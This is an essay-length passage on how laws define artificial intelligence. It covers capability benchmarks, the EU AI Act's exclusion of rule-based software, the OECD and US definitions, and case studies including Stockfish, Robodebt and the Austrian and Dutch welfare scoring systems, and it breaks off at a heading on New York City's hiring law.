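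A current test in the same spirit, ARC-AGI-3, gives a system unfamiliar game-like puzzles without instructions, so it has to work out the goal as well as reach it. In spring 2026 the best models scored below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that it also needed fewer actions than the human baseline. Because the same model earned both scores, a law with a pass mark of 80% would have to specify whether it applied to the model alone or to the model with the software around it.

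The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. Like Υ, the index ranks systems but sets no score at which a program counts as AI.

### A definition built from human ability tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a pass mark for artificial general intelligence (AGI), though not for AI as a whole. It defines AGI as a system that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at using them. Its ten domains of ability come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI. Within each domain, the points are divided among narrower abilities. Mathematics, for example,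 has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
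| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on their website, so the score of 57 is for a product from August 2025 and is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a system can't pass by excelling in a few convenient domains, because psychologists fixed the domains in advance. It also criticizes the definition for leaving open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

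The total has drawn more criticism than the domains. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on storing memories still scores 9 points across the two domains, and doubts that anyone should call a machine that retains nothing generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging for a similar reason and proposes a score that penalises uneven abilities. Multiplying the ten domain scores together and taking the tenth root, instead of using their ordinary average, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scored zero for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

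Hendrycks and colleagues care more about method than Legg and Hutter do. Developers often make up for a model's poor memory by giving it a very long text to work from, or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for real breadth. They object on practical grounds, because long texts are expensive and fail on tasks that take weeks. But if a workaround became cheap and reliable, a strict capability definition would have to count it as memory.

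### How researchers and policy documents define AI

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) sorts definitions of AI using a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. The scheme groups them by whether they are about thinking or behaviour, and by whether they measure a system against people or against an ideal, such as achieving a set goal.

In the first of two surveys of AI researchers in 2019, 98 participants were invited to write their own definition of AI. Only 18 did, and 72% of those definitions were of the ideal type. In the second survey, 86 researchers saw four sample definitions, and 65% preferred one of the two ideal ones. When asked directly which type mattered most, 66% chose an ideal type. The same study included a review of 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019, of which 15 (38%) made recommendations about AI without defining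 it. Among the definitions in the other documents, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour.

The first survey's 72% is weak evidence because it rests on only 18 answers, and the two people who sorted them initially agreed on just 56%. In the second survey, researchers chose the category themselves, so nobody had to sort their answers. Neither sample was random, but the team repeated both surveys with people recruited in other ways and reports the same pattern.

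The result does not show a preference for capability definitions. One of the sample ideal definitions, from Google, describes AI as "computer programming that learns and adapts", which excludes rule-based software. The sample human-behaviour definition, from the Alan Turing Institute, is a capability definition close to Minsky's.

Researchers agreed more about which products are AI than about the wording of a definition. In the first survey, 93% called Apple's assistant Siri AI, 80% said the same of licence-plate readers and 74% of software that compares police booking photographs. They were more divided over the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% called AI. City employees in an earlier study had not counted the plate readers or the photograph software as AI. Krafft and colleagues worry that defining AI by comparison with people directs lawmakers towards hypothetical machines and away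 from products already in use. That worry is weaker now that language models have brought many humanlike abilities into ordinary products, but it still applies to products such as plate readers, which don't resemble people.

### Vague comparisons, calculators and moving standards

Critics of capability definitions often call the comparison with people vague. Bezerra and colleagues object to a UK bill that defined AI by "cognitive abilities", because people can disagree about what those are. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that this wording contains a value judgement about which work counts. AGI Society observed that neither OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a definition or a threshold when they suggested in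 September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

Legislators can answer this objection by naming tasks and standards. Schuett points out that US and EU policymakers already use a technical standard with six levels of driving automation. Applying it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. But someone still has to choose the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and that other weights would be reasonable. A test can also mislead. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unspoken cues.

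The pocket calculator is a more awkward case, because it beats everyone at arithmetic but almost nobody wants to regulate it as AI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates how well a system performs from how widely. Calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but weak. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, a calculator could earn 1 point for fast sums and at most 2 more for arithmetic, if it could read the word problems. Requiring generality therefore excludes the calculator, but it also excludes the plate reader and every other specialised product, including many that lawmakers want to cover.

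The third complaint is that the standard for AI keeps changing. It applies fully to definitions like Rich's, which refer to what people can currently do better than machines. Schuett replies that the AI effect changes what people casually call AI, but that a specific written definition can stay fixed. A fixed standard also lets people make testable predictions. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the AGI definition, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

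Systems may quickly pass a fixed standard, as they did with ARC-AGI-3. This is not a problem if the law is meant to cover every system with a certain ability, but it is a serious one if the law is meant to pick out the few most advanced systems, because the definition will soon cover many ordinary ones.

### The seven test systems

Three capability definitions each classify the seven test systems differently. The first includes any system that does a task for which a person would need intelligence. The second lists two tasks, diagnosing illness and assessing credit. The third requires ability across many unrelated tasks.

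| System | Any task that takes a person intelligence | Diagnosis or credit assessment | Many unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll calculator | In | Out | Out |
| Chess program | In | Out | Out |
| Medical expert system | In | In | Out |
| Credit score | In | In | Out |
| Spam filter | In | Out | Out |
| Large language model | In | In | In |
| Agent | In | In | In |

The broad definition excludes nothing. The two-task list covers both the medical expert system, whose rules people wrote, and the credit score, whose weights came from data. If a legislature listed game-playing and sorting messages instead, the definition would cover the chess program and the spam filter but not the expert system or the credit score. A precise list can still be too broad. Schuett's example is the ability to manipulate physical objects, which vending machines share with industrial robots.

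The required level of ability matters as much as the range. If the last column required 100 points on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, a language model as good as GPT-5 would fail and the column might be empty. With a lower threshold, two systems pass. Both contain a trained model, but the definition doesn't require one. A program written entirely by hand would also pass if it could translate, summarise and fix other programs.

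## The case for excluding rule-based software

A law about AI needs a reason to treat AI differently from other software. People who want to exclude rule-based software say the reason is learned behaviour, which nobody wrote and often nobody can explain.

Suppose a payroll calculator stops paying overtime to people who work 41 hours. A programmer can find the line where someone typed 41 instead of 40 and correct it without changing anyone's tax. A spam filter that blocks a school newsletter has no single line to correct. It adds up the weights of many words, and Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, points out that some of those words may be as ordinary as "will" or "visit". Engineers can retrain the filter on more newsletters, but that also changes how it treats other messages. The behaviour of a large language model depends on billions of numbers, and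 researchers can explain only part of what those numbers do.

Learning systems can also acquire faults that nobody chose. A face recognition system trained on few dark-skinned faces will recognise dark-skinned people poorly, even though no programmer wrote a rule making it do so. Some of the AI Act's duties address this problem and make little sense for hand-written programs. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a draft of the Act, required developers of high-risk systems to train them on relevant and representative data. It needed a separate paragraph for high-risk systems that involve no training, which had to meet only general standards of data management.

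Slovenia (2022) made a similar argument in an informal paper for other EU governments. It said the EU was regulating AI separately because AI systems can be opaque, complex, autonomous and able to change with new data, and it called the result "non-deterministic behaviour". The term is imprecise, since a trained spam filter can give the same answer whenever it receives the same message. The difficulty is that nobody can predict the answer by reading what the programmers wrote.

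This argument relies on the origin of a system's behaviour to predict whether people can understand it, and that prediction is sometimes wrong. The credit score uses weights learned from data, but anyone can read that each missed payment adds 0.8 to the total. Some hand-written programs are so large that nobody understands them as a whole. Clear explanations can also mislead. Trincado Castán cites a research group's warning to the European Commission that expert systems may be risky because they give good explanations, so users follow bad advice when the reasons sound plausible.

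### Existing law and the cost of a broad definition

Many laws already apply to ordinary software. In *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, which is based on evidence to German and French parliamentary committees in May 2021, Glauner (2022) observes that most technology law is organised by use. Healthcare, aviation and nuclear power have separate rules, which usually apply with little regard to whether a product relies on hardware, software or both. EU medical device law, for example, already treats some software as a medical device.

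On its own, this argument would also exclude diagnostic software that learns, because the same medical-device rules apply to it. Glauner accepts this and concludes that the EU needs no AI-specific law, except perhaps for a few new uses. Anyone who wants an AI law that excludes rule-based software must also argue that existing law works better for written rules than for learned behaviour. That is plausible where safety depends on inspecting a design before anyone uses the product, but less so where only the results matter legally, as when a court decides whether an employer paid the right wage.

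Glauner's other complaint, about breadth, had more influence. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, defined an AI system as software that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals that people set, and that its makers developed with a technique from an annexed list. The list covered:

- machine learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems;
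- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of updating probabilities as evidence arrives), and search and optimisation methods.

The last item covered far more than most people call AI. Glauner pointed out that a program that calculates a mean uses a statistical procedure, so it would count as AI, as would almost all existing and future software.

Trincado Castán reports estimates that complying with the AI Act would cost a company from about €5,000 to €400,000, though other researchers dispute them. The Act applies to small firms as well as large ones. Defenders of a broad definition had pointed to laws on automated decisions elsewhere, but a comparable US bill applied only to large companies and a Canadian directive only to government bodies.

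The draft was less alarming than Glauner made it sound, because classifying software as AI did not by itself create duties. Most duties applied only to prohibited or high-risk uses. A shop that used software to average its daily sales would have been using an AI system, but would have had no duties as a result. The broad definition would have mattered to an employer that used a spreadsheet formula to rank job applicants, and supporters of the first draft wanted the law to cover such cases.

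Supporters of an exclusion also argue that it is compatible with technology-neutral law. Trincado Castán argues that neutrality does not require the same rules for technologies with different risks. If learned behaviour creates new risks and simple software does not, a law that regulates both equally places an unfair burden on simple software. But the two sides disagree about whether the risks differ, so the principle of neutrality cannot settle the dispute.

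### How the EU's definition changed

The Commission soon began to describe its draft more narrowly. Kayser-Bril reports in *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that in 2021 Commission staff told public-sector operators that a system was AI only if people did not influence its rules. They said expert systems were not AI, although the draft listed them. A press officer added that AI begins where "a mathematical or algorithmic specification is intractable", meaning roughly that nobody could write out the solution.

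On 22 November 2021, a progress report from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, described an AI system as one that works out how to achieve its goals "by learning, reasoning or modelling". Expert systems reason, so they could qualify. The draft that followed a week later used the same three terms and kept an annexed list of techniques. Kayser-Bril also reported that Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, had proposed on 22 November to cover only "learning systems" in the sense of machine learning, but both documents contradict this.

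According to both documents, the change was meant to exclude traditional software that is "normally not considered as artificial intelligence". That standard depends on what people call AI at the time, and they have stopped using the term for integration and route planning.

In March 2022, a draft opinion from the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which Trincado Castán describes, came close to proposing a learning-only definition. It would have kept machine learning and some optimisation methods but dropped logic-based systems. Some supporters of a learning-only definition accepted that experts call logic-based systems AI, but wanted to exclude them because machine learning is easier to define and causes the opacity problems that the law was meant to solve. The Parliament as a whole did not follow the committee.

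By October 2022, when the Czech Republic chaired the Council, the draft included a recital with the key phrase about rules "defined solely by natural persons". Slovenia objected. It agreed that governments might not want to regulate such systems, but said that many of them, including old expert systems, were still AI. It proposed keeping a broad definition and adding an exemption to the article on the law's scope. This would have exempted a system if people had coded its internal model by hand and it did not then use computational methods to produce outputs that nobody had programmed in advance.

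Slovenia's proposal would have let lawmakers debate which systems to regulate without also deciding what intelligence or inference is. They could also have changed the exemption later without changing the meaning of "AI" in other laws that borrowed the definition. Governments instead put the exclusion in the explanation of the definition.

| Version | What makes a system AI | Position of hand-written rules |
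|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Makers used a listed technique | Expert systems and statistical methods in |
| Council draft, November 2021 | It infers by learning, reasoning or modelling, using listed techniques | Reasoning systems in, "traditional" software out |
| Council position, December 2022 | It infers using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | Out if people alone defined the rules, according to a recital |
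| Parliament position, June 2023 | It has some autonomy and produces outputs that influence its surroundings | No explicit exclusion |
| Final text, 2024 | It has some autonomy and infers how to generate outputs | Out if people alone defined the rules, but encoded knowledge can count as AI |

Under the final Article 3(1), an AI system "infers" from its input how to produce a result that can affect its surroundings, such as a forecast, a piece of text or a decision. It must have some autonomy, and it may or may not adapt after release. Explaining the deal in January 2024, the Council of the EU said the definition was not meant to cover simpler traditional software based on rules defined only by people. The exclusion is in recital 12, not in the article. Judges use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals do not create rules, so a court could read the exclusion narrowly.

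The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, left the wording of Article 3(1) unchanged.

### The OECD and United States definitions

The word "infers" appeared in the Council's drafts without explanation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, then adopted it in November 2023, and the EU aligned its final text with the OECD's.

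The OECD's 2019 definition covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of "human-defined objectives". A payroll calculator arguably fits that wording, because it decides what to pay each worker in pursuit of an aim the employer has set. The 2023 version adds inference, adds content to the list of outputs, and covers "explicit or implicit objectives". People may not have written down the objectives of a system that learns. The new wording makes it easier to argue that the payroll calculator is not AI, but the OECD's definition has no sentence about hand-written rules, which the EU added in its own definition.

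A 2020 US statute copied much of the OECD's 2019 wording and has not been updated to match the 2023 revision. For federal agencies' own use of AI, however, the White House budget office uses the definition in a 2018 defence statute. That definition is based largely on capabilities, and includes systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight. The budget office added an exclusion in a March 2024 memorandum and kept it when it replaced the memorandum in April 2025. Agencies do not have to treat a system as AI if human-defined rules alone determine its behaviour, or if it learns only by repeating exactly what it has observed. The main example is robotic process automation, which performs clerical steps such as copying figures from invoices into an accounts program.

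The same memorandum says that no system is too simple to count as AI, however few parameters it has and however little data its makers used. An agency therefore has to find out where a system's behaviour came from, but not how sophisticated the system is. The European Commission asks about both, which causes most of the difficulty in its guidelines.

### What the Commission means by inference

The European Commission divides Article 3(1) into seven elements, but most of them do little to separate AI from other software. All software runs on machines, and adaptiveness is optional. A system has enough autonomy if it can generate an output "by itself" from data that a person typed in. A payroll calculator can do that, and its output also influences the world because it affects how much people are paid. Whether software counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on whether it infers.

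The legal sense of "infer" covers both obtaining an output, mostly during use, and deriving a model or an algorithm, mostly while the system is being built. The Commission says that "infers how to generate outputs" refers to the building phase. The spam filter easily fits this description because training gave it the weights it uses to classify new messages. It also infers in the first sense when it classifies a particular message as spam.

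Medical expert systems fit less well, because doctors supply the rules during the building phase and the inference engine combines them only later, when someone enters a patient's symptoms. The Commission includes these systems on the grounds that they "learn from knowledge" that experts have encoded. This stretches the word "learn", since entering a rule into MYCIN was no more teaching than entering a tax rate into a payroll calculator. The better reason to include expert systems is that recital 12 lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that enable inference.

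Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, propose a stricter reading in *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), based on the word "how" in the Act's definition of AI. They imagine several systems that decide whether to grant refugees asylum. A system that learns its method from past cases is AI, but one that directly applies rules written by people to each case is not, no matter how complex it is or how much harm it could do. A third system, also based on logic, would be AI because it first works out a method for deciding cases and then applies it.

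Hermanns and colleagues doubt that anyone could build the third system using logic alone, and the logicians they informally asked doubted it too. They compare such programs to a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. A compiler may be extremely complicated, but the people who wrote it decided how it would translate.

Their reading would make the line much clearer, but the recital's reference to logic- and knowledge-based approaches would then cover almost nothing. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a text pointless. Hermanns and colleagues allow that expert systems with large knowledge bases may be an exception. They also point out that nearly every program ever written uses logic and some symbolic representation of its task. If that were enough to make a program AI, the exclusion would exclude almost nothing.

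The Commission tries to avoid both results by describing four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition even if some can infer "in a narrow manner".

The first group speeds up established mathematical methods. A weather model may use machine learning to approximate the physics of clouds so that a forecast takes less time. A satellite network may use it to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth. The Commission leaves these systems out on the grounds that the learned part makes a calculation more efficient but does not change how the system makes decisions.

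The second group is basic data processing, such as searching a database for everyone who bought a product last month. It also includes software that charts past sales without recommending what to sell next. Software that calculates a population average from a survey is in this group too, so Glauner's example is excluded.

Classical heuristics, the third group, are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. The minimax chess program is in this group because it can assess a position without having learned from data. The Commission adds that such methods "may lack adaptability" compared with learning systems. That is often true, but expert systems also lack adaptability.

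The last group is simple predictors. A program might forecast every future share price as the historical average, or use the mean of earlier waiting times to estimate how long a customer will wait for help. Analysts often use such forecasts as a baseline to judge whether a more advanced model is worth the effort.

### Three exclusions and the seven test systems

The Commission's guidelines, Hermanns and colleagues' reading and the US memorandum all exclude some hand-written software. They classify five of the seven test systems the same way.

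| System | Commission's guidelines | Hermanns and colleagues' reading | US memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll calculator | Out | Out | Out |
| Chess program | Out | Out | Out |
| Medical expert system | In, with some doubt | Probably out, with a possible exception | Out |
| Credit score | Disputed | In | In |
| Spam filter | In | In | In |
| Large language model | In | In | In |
| Agent | In | In | In |

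The agent counts as AI under all three definitions because it contains a language model. Its makers wrote the code that passes messages to a browser, but human-defined rules alone do not determine what it does. The EU's recital leads to the same result because it excludes only systems based on rules defined "solely" by people. A developer therefore cannot take a system out of the definition by adding hand-written code to a trained model.

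The two disagreements are over an expert system and a credit score, neither of which learned much from data; the expert system learned nothing at all. The US memorandum applies the same test to both, based only on whether the system's behaviour came from data. This makes its exclusion the clearest of the three, but it leaves out the expert system, even though that program might recommend the wrong antibiotic.

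The Commission's position is harder to apply. Data Protection Report concludes that the guidelines seem to exclude "basic" rules and include complex ones, even if people wrote both. An insurer's business-rule engine is hard to classify on this basis. It combines its rules much as MYCIN did, so if MYCIN reasons, the insurer's program does too. But the insurer's employees wrote every rule, and the program carries them out automatically, which is what the recital excludes. Neither the recital nor the guidelines specify how many rules, or how long a chain of them, would bring a program within the definition.

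Data Protection Report advises companies to check first whether a use is prohibited or high-risk, and to ask whether the tool is AI only if the answer matters. The advice is sensible, but it means a definition meant to save ordinary software companies trouble does so mainly for uses that the Act barely regulates.

### Excluding systems that learn

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, objected to the guidelines as soon as the Commission published a draft in February 2025. Its main complaint, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), is that the guidelines exclude some systems that learn, for reasons unrelated to learning.

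The Commission's guidelines exclude a system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even though it may technically use machine learning. Suppose a shop trains a neural network to predict how many umbrellas it will sell each day. The predictions are wrong by 12 umbrellas on average, and the shop could have done equally well by always predicting last month's mean. Under a literal reading of the guidelines, this network is not AI. The shop then adds weather forecasts to the data and retrains the network, and the average error falls to 5. Under the same reading, the network is now AI, although the shop used the same technique both times.

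This kind of error is harmless in the umbrella example but could matter when software makes decisions about people. A hiring program that learned to rank applicants no better than a crude average would arguably fall outside the definition, while a more accurate one would fall within it. Schuett's example of the self-driving car that cannot recognise pedestrians raises the same problem.

ICCL also calls it "bizarre" to treat many years of use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. Recital 12 says that inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL argues that any one of the three is enough, and that the Commission contradicts the recital when it says some systems can infer yet do no more than process data.

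The Commission kept both passages when it adopted the final guidelines in July 2025. To explain the passage about long use, Data Protection Report suggests that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet understand. The recital offers some support, since it contrasts AI with "simpler traditional software systems". But long use shows only that people are familiar with a method, not that a particular lender applied it to good data. Regulators could have understood the general risks of credit scoring for decades without knowing whether one bank's score is fair.

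Logistic regression is the most important practical case, because lenders and insurers use it widely. According to Data Protection Report, the guidelines could remove many of those firms' systems from the Act. ICCL replies that the exclusion is limited to systems that speed up or improve a calculation. The Commission contrasts such improvements with adjustments to a system's "decision making models". In the credit score, the learned weights are the decision-making model. Changing the weight for a missed payment from 0.8 to 1.2 may lead a lender to refuse someone a loan, but it does not make the calculation faster.

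ICCL's argument is stronger, and an earlier Commission statement supports it. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch asked the Commission about a program that scored jobseekers' chances of finding work for the Austrian employment agency. The program weighted about a dozen characteristics, such as age and gender. A Commission spokesperson would not give a final opinion, but said the program fell under the definition of AI because the weights came from a statistical regression on past records and people had not set them. The credit score works the same way. The statement was about the first draft, which listed statistical methods, but the spokesperson's reasoning did not depend on that list.

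The case for excluding rule-based software does not need the Commission's tests of performance and age. If legislators are worried about behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed, they have no reason to exempt learned behaviour because it is mediocre or old. If they want to exempt simple systems, a limit on complexity would be more transparent, though someone would have to decide where to set it.

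### The chess program Stockfish

The well-known chess program Stockfish has moved from one side of the line to the other. Volunteers have developed it since 2008, and anyone can use or modify it for free. For its first 12 years, it worked much like the chess program among the test systems. Its hand-written formula gave points for pieces, the safety of the king, pawns close to promotion and many other features that chess players would recognise.

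In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to score positions. They used a design called NNUE, which Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square in relation to the king. Most moves change only a few of these inputs, so the program does not have to recalculate the network's whole first layer. If a knight goes from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the numbers for a knight on g1 and adds those for a knight on f3. This makes the network fast enough to score huge numbers of positions on an ordinary processor. According to the developers, Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost.

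Stockfish 11 looks like the Commission's example of a classical heuristic. Stockfish 12 contains a model that learned from data, so it is very probably an AI system. Both versions have the same purpose, and people use them in the same way. Someone who cares only about what software does has no reason to treat them differently, except that the newer one plays better.

Supporters of an exclusion can point out that the switch to a network made the program's scores harder to explain. The older version could show how much of its score for a position came from king safety, mobility and other named factors. The network's score comes from millions of learned numbers that have no such names. This difference would matter a great deal under a law meant to make chess programs explainable. But the older program was not easy to follow either, because its choice of move depended on a search through millions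 of positions, too many for a person to read.

It is also uncertain when the exclusion stopped covering Stockfish. After adding the network, the developers kept the hand-written formula for positions in which one side was far ahead, and they removed it completely only in Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024. The word "solely" settles that part of the question, because a program that uses a network for most positions does not run only on rules that people defined. But for years before 2020, the developers had been adjusting the numbers in the formula automatically, by having versions of the program play thousands of games against each other and keeping the values that scored best. Game results therefore helped determine how much weight the formula gave to factors the programmers had chosen, such as king safety.

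On a strict reading, Stockfish was a learning system well before it had a neural network, because some of its behaviour came from data. This includes the version that looks like the Commission's example of a classical heuristic. Stockfish's first neural network learned largely from scores that the hand-written formula had produced after searching ahead, so much of what it learned came from rules that people wrote.

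## What an exclusion of rule-based software leaves unregulated

A law that treats two versions of the chess program Stockfish differently harms nobody, but the same distinction matters more when software helps decide who gets a benefit, a training course or a job interview. Renda and Engler, who favour a broad definition of AI, accept that a narrow one would be better if only machine learning created significant risks to safety and rights. Grady (2023), in *EU Finally Moving Forward with Machine Learning Act*, argues that this is roughly true, since in his view the novel risks people attribute to AI come from machine learning and most other AI, such as the software in washing machines, is benign. Governments' record of automating welfare decisions is a good test of whether he is right.

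### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits that ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from the Royal Commission that later investigated it. A computer system took the income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights. It compared the result with the income the person had declared at the time. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, and the person did not explain the discrepancy, the system recorded a debt.

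Suppose a student works for half the year, earning A$1,600 a fortnight and A$20,800 in total. She then stops work, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly declares no income. Averaging spreads her earnings across the whole year, at A$800 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$350 each time. It issues a demand for A$4,550 that she does not owe, and the agency could add a 10% penalty.

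The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower. The government promised refunds and paid A$112 million under a settlement in 2021. In June 2026 the court approved another settlement of up to A$548.5 million. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

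People wrote Robodebt's averaging rule and the system learned nothing from data, so the scheme would fall outside both the European Commission's guidelines and the US memorandum. The harm came partly from the rule and partly from automating it. Before Robodebt, the agency had compared tax records with declared incomes for years, but officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details. Robodebt's planners intended to review 866,857 cases from three financial years, and left recipients to prove that the figures were wrong. By late 2016 the agency was sending 20,000 letters a week. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission concluded that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did".

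Supporters of an exclusion say that written rules are easier to inspect and correct than learned behaviour. That was true of Robodebt, but it did not prevent the scheme's errors. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income might conflict with the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme's business rules and wrongly concluded that they reflected the legislation. People who received debt notices could not check the calculation because the notices did not explain it.

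The software that calculates payments for the French welfare agency CNAF is much harder to inspect. According to Kayser-Bril, it runs to millions of lines of code in the old programming language COBOL and has created debts that people did not owe. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers for theft or false accounting based on evidence from faulty accounting software. *Human Experience and AI Regulation* (Bryson, 2024) cites that scandal and a Dutch one as automated injustices that victims found extremely difficult to challenge.

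### The Austrian and Dutch scoring systems

Austria's employment service, the AMS, planned to use the jobseeker score that AlgorithmWatch had asked the Commission about. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, describe how it would have sorted people into three groups:

- Group A had more than a 66% chance of at least three months' work within the next seven months.
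- Group C had less than a 25% chance of at least six months' work within the next two years.
- Group B was everyone else.

The agency planned to spend most of its training budget on group B because it believed expensive courses made little difference to the other groups.

*Information That Matters* (2024) lists gender, age, citizenship, education, health, type of occupation, the local labour market and employment history among the system's inputs. The system counted caring responsibilities only for women. An illustrative model in its documentation deducted 0.14 from a person's score if they were a woman.

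In a logistic model like the credit score, the effect of that deduction depends on the person's score before it is applied. A man with a score of 0.75 has a 68% chance of finding work and goes into group A. An otherwise identical woman scores 0.61, has a 65% chance, and goes into group B, where she gets more help. If the long-term model made the same deduction, it would hurt women near the other cut-off. A man with a score of −1.00 would have a 27% chance and stay in group B, while a similar woman would have a 24% chance and go into group C.

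*Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) simulates a simplified employment service in which a logistic regression predicts who will stay unemployed and two policies use its predictions to allocate training. Under a policy like Austria's, the gap between men's and women's chances of finding work grows to 17 percentage points. Under one like that of Flanders, which gives priority to people at the highest risk, the gap shrinks. The simulation can't show what would have happened in Austria, but because both policies use the same regression, the learning technique doesn't explain why their effects on the gap differ.

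The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal involved a system closer to what people usually fear from AI. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model that estimated the risk that a new application was wrong by comparing it with past ones. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's risk score. Staff then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the reviewers were not told why the model had selected an application.

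Machine learning made it harder to see why officials suspected particular families, and the model discriminated. But machine learning had much less to do with what happened next. Officials interpreted the law so strictly that parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs had to repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Many other families came under suspicion because human investigators were pursuing their childcare agencies. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. A better model would have spared some families from unfair suspicion, but a rule-based program like payroll software would have produced the same ruinous bills if it applied the same repayment rule.

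These cases count against Grady's view if an AI law is meant to prevent serious harm from automated decisions, but less so if it is meant only for novel risks, since miscalculating a debt is an old mistake. Because the cases are scandals rather than a random sample, they cannot show whether hand-written or learned systems go wrong more often.

### The incentive to avoid the definition

An exclusion may also affect which systems people build. Joanna Bryson, who teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, argued in *Wired* in March 2022 against limiting the definition of AI to complex machine learning. According to Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, she warned that this could leave systems without oversight, and said a simple, broad definition would encourage developers to make their AI clear and easy to maintain.

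The summary also quotes Bryson's warning that a definition might push companies and governments to use "the second-best system. Or third", but applies it to definitions that are too broad. The same pressure exists wherever a law places requirements on one technique and not on another. The campaign groups Access Now and AlgorithmWatch made this argument against a narrow definition in AlgorithmWatch's *EU policy makers*, saying that loopholes for rule-based systems would discourage the use of more advanced methods.

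Suppose an insurer spends €60,000 a year complying with an AI law that excludes rule-based software, and its learned model earns €40,000 a year more than hand-written rules would. The insurer can save €20,000 a year by going back to the rules. It would then escape any duty under that law to test whether its rules are unfair, although supporters of the exclusion might welcome the switch because the rules are easier to read.

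If the learned model earned €200,000 more, the insurer would want to keep it and might try to describe it as something else. It could train a model, round the weights and have an employee type them into a scorecard as if they were the company's own policy. An inspector who saw only the scorecard could not tell where the numbers came from.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

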